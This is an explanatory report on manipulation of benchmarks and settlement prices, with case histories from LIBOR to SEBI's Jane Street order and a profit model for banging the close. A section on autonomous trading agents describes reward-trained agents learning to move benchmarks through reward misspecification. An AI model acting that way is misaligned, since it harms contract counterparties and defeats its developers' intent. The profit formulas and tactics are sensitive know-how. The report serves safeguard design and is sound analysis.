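# Safeguards against autonomous trading agents manipulating benchmarks and settlement prices

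## What is a benchmark, and how can a trader be paid by moving one?

A benchmark is a published number that contracts refer to, calculated by a fixed rule from prices, quotes or submissions. Examples include the S&P 500 share index and the interest rate to which a bank ties its business loans. Two parties who sign a contract today often cannot agree on what something will be worth next month, so they agree to use the benchmark's value at that time.

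A settlement price is the price at which a contract is finally valued and paid out. Futures exchanges also set one every day to work out how much each trader has gained or lost so far. The corn or crude oil price on the evening news is often that day's settlement price, according to CME Group (2014), which runs the main Chicago exchanges. The chief international guidance on benchmarks comes from IOSCO, the worldwide association of securities regulators. Its *Principles for Financial Benchmarks* (2013) excludes settlement prices that clearing houses produce only for their own purposes from its definition of "benchmark". This distinction makes little difference for manipulation, since a trader has the same incentive to move either kind of price.

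A corn farmer, for example, sells to a local elevator, a firm that buys and stores grain, at a price that follows the futures market. A futures contract is an obligation to buy or sell a fixed quantity, 5,000 bushels for corn, at a later date for a price agreed now. The local cash price is usually expressed as the futures price plus the "basis", a local adjustment that is usually negative (LaPorte and Gammans, 2021, *Introduction to Grain Marketing*). Under a basis contract, the farmer and the elevator fix the basis at once but leave the futures price open (University of Illinois, 1982). The farmer later picks a day, and the elevator pays that day's futures price plus the agreed basis.

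Suppose the fixed amount is 30 cents and the contract uses the day's settlement price. If corn settles at $4.50, the farmer receives $4.20 a bushel. CME Group's *Grains*, the exchange's published procedure, sets the settlement price of the most important contract month at the volume-weighted average price (VWAP) of trades between 13:14 and 13:15 Chicago time. A VWAP weights each trade's price by its size: if 900 contracts trade at $4.50 and 100 at $4.60, the VWAP is $4.51. The minute from 13:14 to 13:15 is the settlement window, the period whose trades or quotes determine the settlement price. The farmer's price depends on this window even if the farmer doesn't trade in it or know it exists.

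Suppose a grain company owes farmers the day's settlement price on 5 million bushels. Each one-cent rise in that price costs the company $50,000, and each one-cent fall saves it the same amount. That $50,000 is its benchmark exposure, the amount a trader gains or loses for each unit the benchmark moves.

### Five ways to produce a reference number

For some benchmarks, each bank on a panel submits a figure, and an administrator combines the figures by formula. LIBOR, an estimate of the rate at which banks could borrow from one another, worked this way until a scandal discredited it. To move such a benchmark, a manipulator has to influence the people who submit the figures but doesn't have to trade. Outside pressure may not be necessary, because the submitting firm can have its own stake in the result. IOSCO warns of this conflict of interest and considers it worse when staff from the trading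 side of a bank take part in the submission.

Moving a price based on trades in a window, as with corn, takes more, because the manipulator must actually buy or sell at the right time and in enough volume to shift an average that includes everyone else's trades. The volume needed depends on how much others trade. Under CME Group's *Corn*, if nobody trades a contract in the final minute of its last day, the exchange falls back first on trades in the price difference between that contract and the next, then on standing bids and offers for that difference, and finally on the previous day's price. An order that never trades could therefore affect the settlement price when the window is empty.

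An auction gathers buy and sell orders over a period and matches them at one price. Nasdaq's closing auction sets the closing prices of its shares. The exchange's new yes-or-no options on the Nasdaq-100 index, which the US securities regulator approved in April 2026, settle on those prices. The balance of orders at the time of matching determines the price, so a manipulator would have to add enough orders on one side to move it. To manipulate an index, they would have to do this in enough of its member shares to move the index.

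An oracle is a service that supplies an outside fact or price to a contract that settles automatically. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) describes the oracle behind the short Bitcoin contracts on Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade claims that pay $1 if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. Several data firms each compute a VWAP across the exchanges they cover. Independent operators of the oracle network, Chainlink, take the median of those figures, and the network publishes the median of the operators' results. Although the combined price draws on many exchanges, a large enough push on the biggest one can move it, because other traders close price gaps between exchanges within moments. Dai and colleagues found that the price on Binance, the largest exchange, was typically within about 0.025% of the oracle's.

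Other contracts pay on an event and name the source that decides it, such as a weather station for a day's temperature. To manipulate the outcome, someone has to influence the source or what it measures. In April 2026, Michigan Public's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* reported an investigation at Charles de Gaulle Airport in Paris, where an unusual temperature spike had earned a Polymarket trader thousands of dollars. *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim) reported two such spikes that month and said the national weather agency had filed a complaint. Tampering was only suspected at that stage, but if it happened, it required access to a thermometer and no trading skill.

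Software that can only send orders is a danger mainly to benchmarks calculated from trades, auctions and price oracles. If it can also send messages, supply data or pay someone, it could manipulate benchmarks that rely on submissions or named sources.

### Losing on the trades, gaining on the contract

Corn futures end in the delivery of corn. Many other contracts are settled in cash. Instead of delivering anything, one side pays the other a sum calculated from a price or index named in the contract. Options can settle this way too. A call option gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy at a fixed price, and a put option gives the same right to sell. A binary option pays a fixed sum if the price finishes on the chosen side of a set level, called the strike, and nothing otherwise. Cash settlement lets a trader hold contracts on the price of a far larger quantity of something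 than he ever buys or sells.

The other ingredient is price impact, the change in price caused by a trader's own orders. A simple model appears in Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*. If a trader buys a quantity v, then

next market price = current price + f(v) + random noise

price the trader pays = current price + κv

The term f(v) is permanent impact, which shifts the market price for everyone afterwards. The term κv is temporary impact, an extra cost that only the trader pays and that grows with the size of the order. Selling works the same way with the signs reversed. A trader who pushes a price up therefore buys at a high price and usually sells later at a lower one, so the push normally loses money on its own.

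Moving a price can be profitable when somebody owes the trader money according to that price. The *Futures Glossary* of the CFTC, the US futures regulator, describes the classic version, called "marking the close" or "banging the close". A trader buys or sells a large number of futures in the closing period to benefit an even larger position that settles in cash based on that day's futures price. More broadly, marking the close means trading near the end of a session to influence the closing or settlement price.

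The numbers in this version of the grain company example are invented and rather generous to the scheme. The company sells 100 futures contracts, or 500,000 bushels, in the settlement window and lowers the settlement price by a cent. The next morning it buys them back at an average of two cents a bushel more than it sold them for, losing $10,000. But it saves $50,000 on the 5 million bushels it owed farmers for. Whether the scheme is profitable depends on how far 100 contracts can move the price in a busy minute of corn trading, which may be less than a cent.

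Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman (2019), in *An Agent-Based Model of Financial Benchmark Manipulation*, write the manipulator's result as a sum of two parts:

total = trading result + (benchmark exposure × benchmark)

One simulated market had ten ordinary traders and one manipulator, who also held a contract that gained or lost 40 for each point the volume-weighted average price (VWAP) benchmark rose. When the manipulator pushed the benchmark in its favor, its trading result fell, but its total result, including the contract, rose. The ordinary traders as a group also did better, because the manipulator traded with them at generous prices. The loss fell on whoever held the other side of the contract, who might never trade in that market. The traders best placed to notice the odd trades therefore had no reason to object to them.

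### Spoofing, collusion and hedging

Spoofing means placing orders one intends to cancel, to mislead others about supply or demand. A trader who bangs the close wants the orders to trade, because only completed trades count towards a VWAP. US law treats the two separately. Congress added one clause to the commodities statute that covers spoofing and another that covers "intentional or reckless disregard" for orderly trading in the closing period (Raisler, 2013, *Dodd-Frank Disruptive Trading Provisions*). The two can still overlap, for example when a benchmark falls back on quotes instead of trades.

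One trader with one large exposure is enough to move a settlement price, whereas collusion takes at least two traders who compete less hard than they otherwise would. Collusion has received much of the attention in discussions of AI and markets. Fair Observer's *How AI-Powered Collusion in Stock Trading Could Hurt Price Formation* (2023), for instance, presents a warning from the finance scholars Winston Wei Dou and Itay Goldstein that trading programs may come to collude inadvertently.

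Lawful hedging is much harder to tell apart from manipulation. A hedge is a position that offsets a risk the trader already has. Suppose the grain company had earlier bought 1,000 futures contracts, covering the whole 5 million bushels, to protect itself against a rise in what it would owe. On the day the farmers choose, it no longer needs the contracts, so it sells all 1,000 in the settlement window to get a price as close as possible to the one it must pay. This sale is ten times the size of the manipulative sale above and may well push the price down further. But the company gains almost nothing from the fall, because its savings on grain are offset by its losses on futures. Volume near the close is therefore weak evidence of manipulation on its own, and the trader's net exposure across all its positions is far more informative.

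Dai and colleagues make a related argument about the Bitcoin contracts. When one side of a yes-or-no contract is almost certain to win, the contract's value barely responds to the price of Bitcoin, so a dealer who sold it has almost nothing to hedge. Hedging therefore doesn't explain a burst of Bitcoin trading in the last seconds of such a contract.

### Agents that choose their own orders

An autonomous trading agent is software that chooses its own orders to pursue a goal, without a person approving each one. Much other computer trading follows instructions that a person wrote in advance, such as selling a tenth of a holding every five minutes.

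One way to build such an agent is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to raise a numerical reward. At each step the program receives a state, which for a corn trader might be the time, recent prices and its current holdings. It takes an action, such as an order to sell 20 contracts, and then receives a reward, typically the money made or lost. The rule that links states to actions is called the policy. It is close to random at first, but over many simulated trading days, training makes actions with better results more likely. Training usually aims to raise the total reward over the whole day, so a sale that loses money at 13:14 becomes more likely if a larger gain regularly follows at 13:15.

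The program can learn how prices respond to orders without being told. *(Deep) Learning to Trade* (Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino, 2025) examined whether simulated traders of this kind could learn, among other things, to adjust for their own price impact. The traders behaved similarly to the best possible policy, though in some conditions not to the same extent.

Language-model agents instead get their goals from a developer's written instructions. Each is built on a model trained on a vast body of text, and the developer gives it tools for reading prices and sending orders. It can trade plausibly in a market it has never practiced in. Its training text very likely includes accounts of how traders banged the close, so it could form a manipulative plan from general knowledge, even if it was never rewarded for trading. A developer can also forbid banging the close in plain words, which is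 impossible with a program whose only inputs are numbers. The two kinds of agent overlap, since developers now use reinforcement learning on language models as well.

The central concern is that an agent rewarded for profit can learn to move the benchmark. A firm that wants its agent to make money will naturally reward it with the firm's profit, which includes whatever the firm's contracts pay. The reward then contains the term benchmark exposure × benchmark. If the exposure is positive, every action that raises the benchmark raises this term, and training favours that action whenever the gain exceeds the cost of the trades. The term rises by the same amount whether the benchmark rose on news or because the agent pushed it. Tsaknaki and colleagues connect unintended manipulation of this general sort to reward misspecification, a familiar problem in machine learning in which the reward omits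 part of what the designer wanted. Here it omits the requirement that the agent not try to influence the settlement price.

The concern depends on how the agent is trained. An agent trained only on recorded prices cannot learn to profit by moving a benchmark, because recorded prices do not react to its orders. It needs a simulator that includes price impact, or experience in a live market. Firms have good reason to provide one or the other, since an agent that ignores its own price impact will trade badly.

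## How were benchmarks and settlement prices manipulated in the past?

Regulators have punished attempts to manipulate benchmarks and settlement prices for interest rates, currencies, energy and shares. The traders in these cases asked colleagues for help, coordinated with rivals in chat rooms or placed bursts of orders to move a rate or price that determined the value of other positions they held.

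### LIBOR

Contracts worth hundreds of trillions of dollars, from swaps between banks to home loans, referred to LIBOR. In the mid-2000s, the administrator calculated the dollar rate by taking submissions from sixteen banks, dropping the four highest and four lowest, and averaging the other eight.

Dropping the highest and lowest figures limits how far one bank can move LIBOR, but a false figure can still move it. Suppose a bank whose honest figure is 5.30%, inside the middle eight, submits 5.40%. The administrator drops the 5.40% as one of the top four, and another bank's figure, say 5.33%, enters the average in place of the 5.30%. LIBOR rises by 0.03 divided by eight, or 0.00375 of a percentage point. For a bank due to receive three months' interest at LIBOR on $10 billion, that is worth about $94,000. These numbers are invented, but banks did hold positions of this size.

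Barclays was the first bank to settle, agreeing in June 2012 to pay about $450 million to the CFTC, the US Justice Department and the Financial Services Authority, then the UK's regulator. Its derivatives traders held swaps and futures whose value depended on LIBOR, and they asked the colleagues who made the bank's LIBOR submissions to raise or lower them. The UK regulator counted at least 173 such requests about the dollar rate alone between 2005 and 2009. One submitter answered, "Done…for you big boy". During the financial crisis Barclays also submitted figures that were too low, to avoid looking short of money rather than to benefit its traders' positions.

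The messages were most of the evidence, because a submission is an estimate and nobody can tell from the figure alone that it is a hundredth of a percentage point too high. UBS settled for about $1.5 billion later in 2012 and Deutsche Bank for about $2.5 billion in 2015, and traders' written requests were again central to both cases. In July 2025, the UK Supreme Court quashed the criminal convictions of two traders, Tom Hayes and Carlo Palombo.

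### The currency fix and ISDAfix

The WM/Reuters 4 p.m. fix is a set of exchange rates that investment funds use to value their holdings. At the time of the scandal, its administrator calculated the main rates from trades and quotes in a one-minute window around 4 p.m. in London.

A bank becomes exposed to the fix through its clients' orders. If clients ask to buy €500 million at the fix, the bank agrees to sell them the euros at a rate not yet known, and it must buy those euros before or during the window. It profits if the fix is above the average price it paid, and each hundredth of a cent of difference per euro is worth $50,000.

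The bank therefore had an honest reason to buy €500 million at about 4 p.m., and its trades alone were weak evidence of manipulation. But traders at rival banks were telling one another in chat rooms how much their clients wanted to buy or sell. They could then combine orders that pointed the same way and move opposing orders outside the window. In one episode described by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, HSBC made about $162,000 and the traders congratulated one another. In November 2014 the authority fined Citibank, HSBC, JPMorgan, RBS and UBS about £1.1 billion in total, and the CFTC fined them more than $1.4 billion. In May 2015 Citicorp, JPMorgan, Barclays and RBS pleaded guilty in the US to conspiring to fix the price of dollars and euros.

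ISDAfix was a daily set of interest-rate swap rates, which banks used to settle options on those swaps, known as swaptions. For the dollar rates, a broker recorded the prices on its screen at 11 a.m. in New York and sent them to a panel of banks, which could adjust them before submitting. A bank with swaptions to settle could trade through the broker just before 11 to move the prices on the screen, submit a false rate, or do both. The CFTC found that Barclays had tried both methods between 2007 and 2012. Under CFTC orders, Barclays paid $115 million in 2015, Citibank $250 million in 2016 and Goldman Sachs $120 million later that year. In these orders too, the CFTC cited traders' own words alongside their trades.

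### Amaranth and Optiver

Amaranth, a US hedge fund, is a standard example of banging the close. The New York Mercantile Exchange set the settlement price of an expiring natural gas future at the volume-weighted average price (VWAP) of the final half hour of trading on its last day. US authorities alleged that on expiry days in early 2006 Amaranth built up futures before that half hour and then sold them during it. It held much larger swap positions elsewhere that gained when the settlement price fell. Its head gas trader, Brian Hunter, wrote in an instant message that he hoped to see the expiring contract "smashed on settle".

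The fund collapsed that September from losses on other gas positions. It settled in 2009 for $7.5 million, far below the penalties the energy regulator had first proposed. The regulator also fined Hunter $30 million, but an appeals court threw out the fine in 2013 because only the CFTC had authority over futures. Hunter settled with the CFTC in 2014 for $750,000. No court gave a final ruling that Amaranth had moved the price.

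Optiver, a Dutch trading firm, used a subtler form of exposure in March 2007. The exchange let traders agree early in the day to buy or sell oil and fuel futures at that day's settlement price. Suppose a firm agrees to buy 1,000 crude oil contracts, each for 1,000 barrels, at the settlement price. It sells 250 ordinary futures at $60.10 a barrel just before the settlement window, then sells another 750 inside the window, pushing the VWAP, and so the settlement price, down to $60.00. The firm has now bought and sold 1,000 contracts. If the 750 sold inside the window also average $60.00, they break even, and the 250 sold earlier earn ten cents on each of 250,000 barrels, or $25,000.

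Selling in the window would have been an ordinary way to offset the purchases, but Optiver profited by selling part of the position early, at a price it expected its later sales to push down. The CFTC alleged 19 attempts, at least five of them successful, and a profit of about $1 million. When the exchange noticed the trading and asked about it, Optiver answered falsely, according to the CFTC. Staff made the purpose plain in emails and recorded calls, where they talked about bullying the market. Optiver paid $14 million in 2012.

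### Athena Capital Research

Athena Capital Research, a New York algorithmic trading firm, is the closest of these cases to an autonomous trading agent. Ten minutes before the close, Nasdaq began to publish the imbalance between buy and sell orders in its closing auction. When buy orders exceeded sell orders, Athena placed an order to sell in the auction and used ordinary trading before the auction to buy the shares it would need. This part of its strategy was useful because it supplied shares the auction lacked.

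The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) objected to Athena's trading in the last two seconds before 4 p.m., when few others could respond. Athena's program held back some of its buying until then, which raised the price at which Athena would sell all the shares it had gathered in the auction. When sell orders exceeded buy orders, the program did the opposite. Athena did this on nearly every trading day in the second half of 2009, and it often accounted for more than 70% of the trading in the affected shares in those final seconds.

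Athena's staff designed the strategy and called the late trades "gravy", and a manager urged a colleague to make them large enough. The program did not learn, but it found opportunities and sent orders without anyone approving each one. In 2014 Athena paid $1 million, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings, to settle what the SEC called its first manipulation case against a high-frequency trading firm.

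### What SEBI alleges against Jane Street

The largest recent case is still open. On 3 July 2025 SEBI, India's securities regulator, issued an interim order accusing the US trading firm Jane Street of manipulating two share indices. The National Stock Exchange (NSE) sent the order to its members with its *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025). The order contains allegations, because SEBI issued it without first hearing the firm and on prima facie evidence, meaning evidence that would suffice if nobody rebutted it.

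Between January 2023 and March 2025, Jane Street made about 36,500 crore rupees in India (a crore is ten million), which Fortune (2025) put at $4.3 billion. It gained about 43,300 crore on index options and lost about 7,700 crore on shares and futures. Most of the case brought by SEBI, India's securities regulator, concerns Bank Nifty, an index of 12 bank shares. Bank Nifty options pay out based on the index's closing value on the day they expire. That value is calculated from each share's volume-weighted average price between 15:00 and 15:30.

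Trading in Bank Nifty options was far larger than trading in the 12 shares that make up the index. SEBI counts each option as the value of shares that would gain or lose as much from a small move in the index, a measure traders call delta. On this basis, options turnover on 17 January 2024 was 353 times that of the shares. About 1.6 million participants traded the options that day, while 4,675 traded all three of the index's largest shares. A trader who moved the share prices could therefore change the value of a far larger quantity of options, mostly held by people who followed the share market only through the index.

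SEBI calls the first pattern "intraday index manipulation" and uses 17 January 2024, Jane Street's most profitable day in Bank Nifty options, as its example. The index opened about 3% down after poor results from HDFC Bank. Between 09:15 and 11:47, Jane Street bought 4,370 crore rupees' worth of the bank shares and futures on them, and it accounted for 15% to 25% of all trading in most of these shares. In the first eight minutes, the firm bought 572 crore rupees' worth of six large banks and the index rose by about 600 points, according to extracts of the order on TaxTMI (2025), an Indian legal site.

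That same morning, Jane Street bought put options and sold call options until it had a bearish position equivalent to 32,115 crore, 7.3 times its purchases of shares and futures. A 1% fall in the index would earn the firm roughly 320 crore on that position. From 11:49 the firm sold its shares and futures, and the index closed near its low for the day. Jane Street lost 61.6 crore on the shares and futures and made 735 crore on the options. SEBI argues that the morning purchases held the index up while Jane Street took its options position at good prices, and that the afternoon sales pushed it down again.

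SEBI calls the second pattern "extended marking the close". On 10 July 2024, Jane Street traded little in the bank shares until 14:30. In the last hour, it sold about ₹2,800 crore of shares, share futures and index futures, while its bearish options position grew from ₹27,225 crore to ₹44,154 crore. Its selling made up more than a third of all trading in the share futures.

In February 2025 NSE, on SEBI's instructions, warned Jane Street to avoid the large positions and not to trade this way. SEBI says the firm did it again in May, this time pushing up the broader Nifty index. On 15 May it bought about 7,400 crore rupees of futures in the last two hours while holding options that gained if the index rose. It bought no shares directly, which SEBI read as a pretense of heeding the warning.

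SEBI listed 21 days, 15 with the first pattern and six with the second. It counted the full options profit on those days, 4,843 crore rupees (about $570 million), as unlawful gain. It refused to deduct the losses on shares and futures, which it treated as the cost of the scheme.

### How strong is the evidence?

The gap in size between the two positions and the repetition are the most persuasive parts of SEBI's case. The high profits are weaker evidence, because SEBI chose the days largely from a list of the 30 most profitable, and it accepts in the order that profit is no sign of illegality. SEBI also did not estimate how much of the options profit came from Jane Street's own price impact. Some of it may have come from a fall that would have happened anyway, on a day that had begun with bad news.

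A more serious problem is that SEBI's measure of price impact shows that Jane Street traded aggressively, but not how far the index would have moved without the firm. SEBI took the difference between the price of each Jane Street trade and the price of the trade before it, then added up the differences. A firm that repeatedly buys at the seller's asking price will score high on this measure even if the price falls back each time. By this measure, Jane Street's trades on the afternoon of 17 January pushed Bank Nifty down by 55,714 points and everyone else's pushed it up by 55,401, when the whole index stood at about 46,000. The figure for everyone else is the actual change in price minus Jane Street's score, so it will always look like resistance.

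The order's account of 10 July has a similar gap. SEBI describes a sharp decline in the index in the last 45 to 60 minutes, but its own table shows that Bank Nifty futures rose slightly, from 52,283 when Jane Street began selling them to 52,312 when it stopped. Their whole range in that hour was about 0.2%. The price might have risen further without the sales, though the price record alone cannot show whether it would have. On a position of 44,154 crore, even a tenth of a percent is worth about 44 crore.

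### Jane Street's defense

Jane Street denies manipulation and calls its trades conventional index arbitrage, according to Business Standard's *Jane Street should explain trading strategies, Sebi tells SAT in hearing* (2026). An index arbitrageur trades on gaps between the index levels implied by options and by shares. If the options imply a higher level, the arbitrageur buys the shares and uses options to bet against the index. The two prices must meet at expiry, so the arbitrageur earns the gap whichever way the market moves. Since the options pay out on the average share price of the last half hour, an honest arbitrageur would also sell the shares during that half hour.

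Arbitrage could explain much of the trading on 17 January, including the heavy selling near the close, but not the sizes of the positions. An arbitrageur's two positions roughly match, but Jane Street's purchases covered only about a seventh of its options position. The rest was a bet that the index would fall. Such a bet is lawful on its own, but it gave the firm a strong interest in how its afternoon sales affected the index.

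In a letter to SEBI in August 2024, Jane Street said the trades were meant to "remove unwanted delta", that is, to hedge. The morning purchases on 17 January fit that description because they offset part of a bearish position. The sales on 10 July do not, at least on the positions SEBI lists, because hedging a bearish position would have meant buying shares, and selling them made the position more bearish.

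At a hearing on 4 September 2026, the firm told the Securities Appellate Tribunal, which hears appeals against SEBI, that two earlier reviews of its trading had found no evidence of manipulation: NSE's report of November 2024 and a SEBI surveillance report of December 2024. According to the firm, both reviews covered January 2023 to April 2024 (Kochuveedan, 2026, *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation*). Twelve of SEBI's 21 days, including 17 January, fall in that period. The other nine, including 10 July and all three days in May 2025, came later. Only one of the six days in the second pattern falls in the period, so the reviews could help Jane Street much more on the first pattern.

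### The appeal

Jane Street deposited the 4,843 crore on 14 July 2025, according to Kansal's *Jane Street and the Expiry Day Trap*. A week later, SEBI's *Update on the Jane Street Interim Order* (2025) confirmed that several of the restrictions, including the trading ban, had ended when the firm made the deposit. An instruction not to engage in manipulation stayed in force. The firm had not resumed trading in India by October 2026, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court* (2026).

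So far the appeal has been about documents. Jane Street wants the surveillance report, SEBI's correspondence with NSE, and full order logs that identify its counterparties. On 5 October its lawyer argued that the bank shares had risen while the firm was selling and had moved regardless of its trades. SEBI's lawyer replied the next day that the firm already had more than 10 gigabytes of data and should explain its trading. He said the order would "probably be vacated" if the firm could satisfy SEBI that it had not manipulated the market.

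On 7 October the tribunal asked SEBI to specify what it had shared beyond its legal duty, according to Business Standard's *SAT seeks details of documents Sebi shared with Jane Street beyond duty* (2026). SEBI also argued that the counterparties' names were irrelevant because it had not accused Jane Street of colluding with them. The tribunal reserved its decision on 21 October, according to Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* (2026). The decision will settle only which records the firm may see. At that point SEBI was still investigating, and neither it nor the tribunal had made a final finding of manipulation.

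SEBI has applied the same theory to smaller firms. On 16 September 2026 it barred two related Indian entities, Prrsaar Sampada and Chaubara Eats, and ordered them and four individuals to deposit 28.12 crore rupees. According to The New Indian Express' *SEBI cracks down on two 'desi' Jane Street for F&O manipulation* (2026), the two entities allegedly placed large options orders that they left unexecuted, then alternately bought and sold futures on thinly traded shares to move the price towards those orders. This too is an interim order, issued without a hearing.

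### What proved each case

The authorities nearly always had the traders' own words.

| Case | Words from the people involved | Trading data | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBOR | Requests to submitters | Little use, as no trades set the rate | Settlements, some convictions later quashed |
| Currency fix | Chat rooms shared by rival banks | Trades around 4 p.m. | Fines and guilty pleas |
| ISDAfix | Messages and calls | Trades just before 11 a.m. | Settlements |
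| Amaranth | Instant messages | Sales in the final half hour | Settlements |
| Optiver | Emails and recorded calls | Sales before and during the window | Settlement |
| Athena | Emails about "gravy" | Over 70% of volume in the last seconds | Settlement, nothing admitted |
| Jane Street | Brief explanations to SEBI | Almost the whole case | Undecided |

In all six of the closed cases, messages or calls supplied much of the evidence of purpose. That count probably overstates how much authorities need them, because an authority that finds no messages may never bring a case, and a firm with damaging emails has more reason to settle. Authorities can also lose in court, as the CFTC did against the trading firm DRW in 2018. Messages were still important because every scheme except LIBOR involved trades that somebody could have made for an honest reason, such as filling a client's order or offsetting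 a position before it settled, and the messages ruled that reason out.

The Jane Street case is the exception because SEBI infers intent from the size, timing and reversal of the trades. It argues that, on the balance of probability, the trades had no economic purpose other than manipulation. It also writes that Jane Street "and its trading systems" knew the morning's prices were artificial, because the systems were built to reverse the purchases later. If that reasoning survives the appeal, it would also apply to a strategy that a program had learned for itself. Otherwise, regulators may struggle to make a case against any firm whose staff never wrote down what they were doing.

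Such firms could become more common. Staff at Athena had to decide how much to trade in the last two seconds, and their emails recorded the decision. A trading agent can learn how much to trade through reinforcement learning, without anyone discussing it. Some written evidence would probably survive, such as the reward the developers chose, the test results, and anything staff wrote when they noticed where the profits came from. But there would be no requests to colleagues like those that did so much to prove the manipulation of LIBOR.

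SEBI started looking into Jane Street after press reports about a lawsuit in which the firm accused a rival, Millennium, of using its secret strategy for Indian options. The case against Prrsaar Sampada began instead with surveillance alerts, after NSE and SEBI noticed that the firm was making unusually large profits on stock options while losing money on futures on the same shares. Such an alert works just as well when the trader is a program, although a lawful hedger can show the same combination of gains and losses.

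## When does it pay to move a settlement price?

A short calculation shows when the gain on a contract exceeds the loss on the trades that move its settlement price.

Let E be the trader's benchmark exposure, so the contract gains E for each unit the settlement price rises. Let k be the price impact of each unit bought. If the trader buys q units, the price rises steadily by a total of kq. After settlement, the price returns to its old level, where the trader sells all q units.

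The first unit costs almost nothing extra and the last costs the full kq extra, so the trader overpays by kq/2 on average and loses kq²/2 in total. If the contract settles on the last price, it gains E × kq. Therefore

profit = kEq − kq²/2

Each extra unit traded adds kE to the gain on the contract, while the extra loss starts near zero and reaches kq at the q-th unit. Profit is highest when the two are equal, at q = E, where it is kE²/2.

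Suppose E is 10,000 and k is 0.0001. The trader buys 10,000 units and the price rises by 1. The contract gains 10,000, the trades lose 5,000, and the profit is 5,000.

Doubling the exposure quadruples the profit. A higher k raises the gain and the loss in proportion, so the most profitable purchase is the same size in a thin market as in a busy one, but earns more in the thin one. The most profitable targets are therefore small markets that settle large contracts. Zhang (2021), in *Competition and Manipulation in Derivative Contract Markets*, gives the example of natural gas in Houston. The benchmark there drew on trades of about 1.4 million MMBtu (a unit of energy) a week, while the futures that settled on it covered more than 75 million MMBtu for many delivery months. Many traders held those futures, on both sides, but even a modest share of the total could exceed a week's trading in the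 gas itself.

The trader doesn't need to dominate the market either. In *A Framework for the Analysis of Market Manipulation* (2012), Ledgerwood and Carpenter argue that the key requirement is a willingness to lose money on the trades, and that a firm with a small market share can move a published index a long way by placing those trades strategically.

### Settling on an average

Now suppose the contract settles on the average price over a window, and the trader spreads the buying evenly across it. The price still ends kq higher, but the average rises by only half as much:

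profit = kEq/2 − kq²/2

The most profitable purchase falls to E/2 and the profit to kE²/8. With the same numbers, the trader buys 5,000 units and raises the average by 0.25. The trader gains 2,500 on the contract and loses 1,250 on the trades, which leaves a profit of 1,250, a quarter of the earlier figure. Results like this are one reason to settle contracts against average prices, and theoretical work by Duffie and Dworczak, which Shearer and colleagues cite, favors the VWAP in particular.

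However, the trader can buy everything at the start of the window instead. If the price stays up until the end, nearly the whole average is kq higher and the profit returns to about 5,000. Averaging protects the settlement price only to the extent that price impact fades within the window. If the effect of each purchase disappears after a tenth of the window, the trader must buy ten times to keep the average up. The most profitable plan is then to buy 1,000 units each time, which gains 1,000 on the contract and loses 500 on the trades, for a profit of 500.

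*High Frequency Manipulation at Futures Expiry* (Agarwalla, Jacob and Varma, 2014) describes a suspected manipulation that averaging should have made unprofitable. On 27 September 2012, the day its futures expired, an Indian share rose from ₹69 to ₹88 in the last ten minutes of trading. Trades in the final three minutes averaged ₹14.5 above the earlier price, but the settlement price, a VWAP over half an hour, rose by only about ₹7. More shares were traded in those three minutes than the suspected group's futures covered. If the group had bought them all from traders outside the group, it would have lost about twice as much on the shares as it gained on the futures.

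SEBI alleged that the group traded mostly with itself through connected entities, so one entity received what another overpaid. Trading this way removes most of the kq²/2 from the calculation, and therefore most of the protection that averaging gives. SEBI later lifted its interim restrictions on the group, but its investigation was still open when Agarwalla and colleagues wrote.

### What the simple model leaves out

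The model leaves out the spread, the gap between the prices at which a trader can buy and sell at any moment. The spread removes the incentive to manipulate when the exposure is small. If buying and reselling a unit costs an extra 0.02, the first unit is worth buying only when kE exceeds 0.02, which requires an exposure above 200. With the averaged price and even buying, the exposure must exceed 400.

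The example also assumes that the trader can sell 10,000 units without pushing the price down. If selling costs as much as buying did, the most profitable purchase under last-price settlement halves to 5,000 units, and the profit halves to 2,500. The trader also risks news moving the price before the sale, and may face a fine.

Donier, Bonart and colleagues (2014) describe a "universally observed" square-root law of price impact, under which an order four times as large moves the price only twice as far. If the price follows this curve as the trader buys, the most profitable purchase under last-price settlement is E/2, and the profit grows with E to the power 1.5, compared with 2 in the straight-line model. Large exposures are still disproportionately profitable, but less so.

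How other traders respond is the hardest thing to model. If they recognize that someone is pushing the price up, they can sell to the manipulator at the inflated price and limit the rise. Agarwalla and colleagues argue that the alleged Indian scheme depended on speed, because slower buying would have given others time to sell. They also point out that some traders in a settlement window deliberately ignore the price. An arbitrageur whose futures settle at the average price may sell an equal number of shares every 30 seconds, whatever the price, because a gain on the futures offsets any loss on the shares.

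### Yes-or-no contracts

A small push across the strike can change the whole payout of a yes-or-no contract. Suppose a trader holds 10,000 contracts that each pay 1 if the last price is above the strike, and the price is 0.10 below it just before settlement. With k at 0.0001, buying just over 1,000 units lifts the price past the strike. The trader loses about 50 on those trades and receives 10,000 from the contracts. The same push would have earned the trader only 1,000 on an ordinary contract with an exposure of 10,000.

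Closing a gap of size d between the price and the strike costs the trader d²/2k. In this example, the push is profitable for any gap up to about 1.4. Beyond that, the trader loses more on the trades than the contracts pay. The trader has no reason to push the price far past the strike, or to push at all if the price is already safely above it.

In a real market, other people's orders may move the price back after a push. Suppose the price's remaining random movement is normally distributed with standard deviation s. When the price is at the strike, a small push raises the expected payout by about 0.4 × 10,000 / s per unit of price. This rate is the trader's exposure, which is about 40,000 when s is 0.10 and about 400,000 when s has shrunk to 0.01. In the last moments before settlement, exposure therefore grows sharply for a contract near its strike and shrinks to almost nothing for one far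 from it.

Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contract pays according to whether Bitcoin ends the five minutes higher than it began. Unchained, a cryptocurrency news site, explained that anyone who can move the reference price in the final moments can influence which side wins. In the theoretical model of Dai and colleagues, such contracts transfer wealth from ordinary prediction-market traders to manipulators. They also make the price of the underlying asset less informative, even though the asset becomes easier to trade.

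### Can manipulation survive when others expect it?

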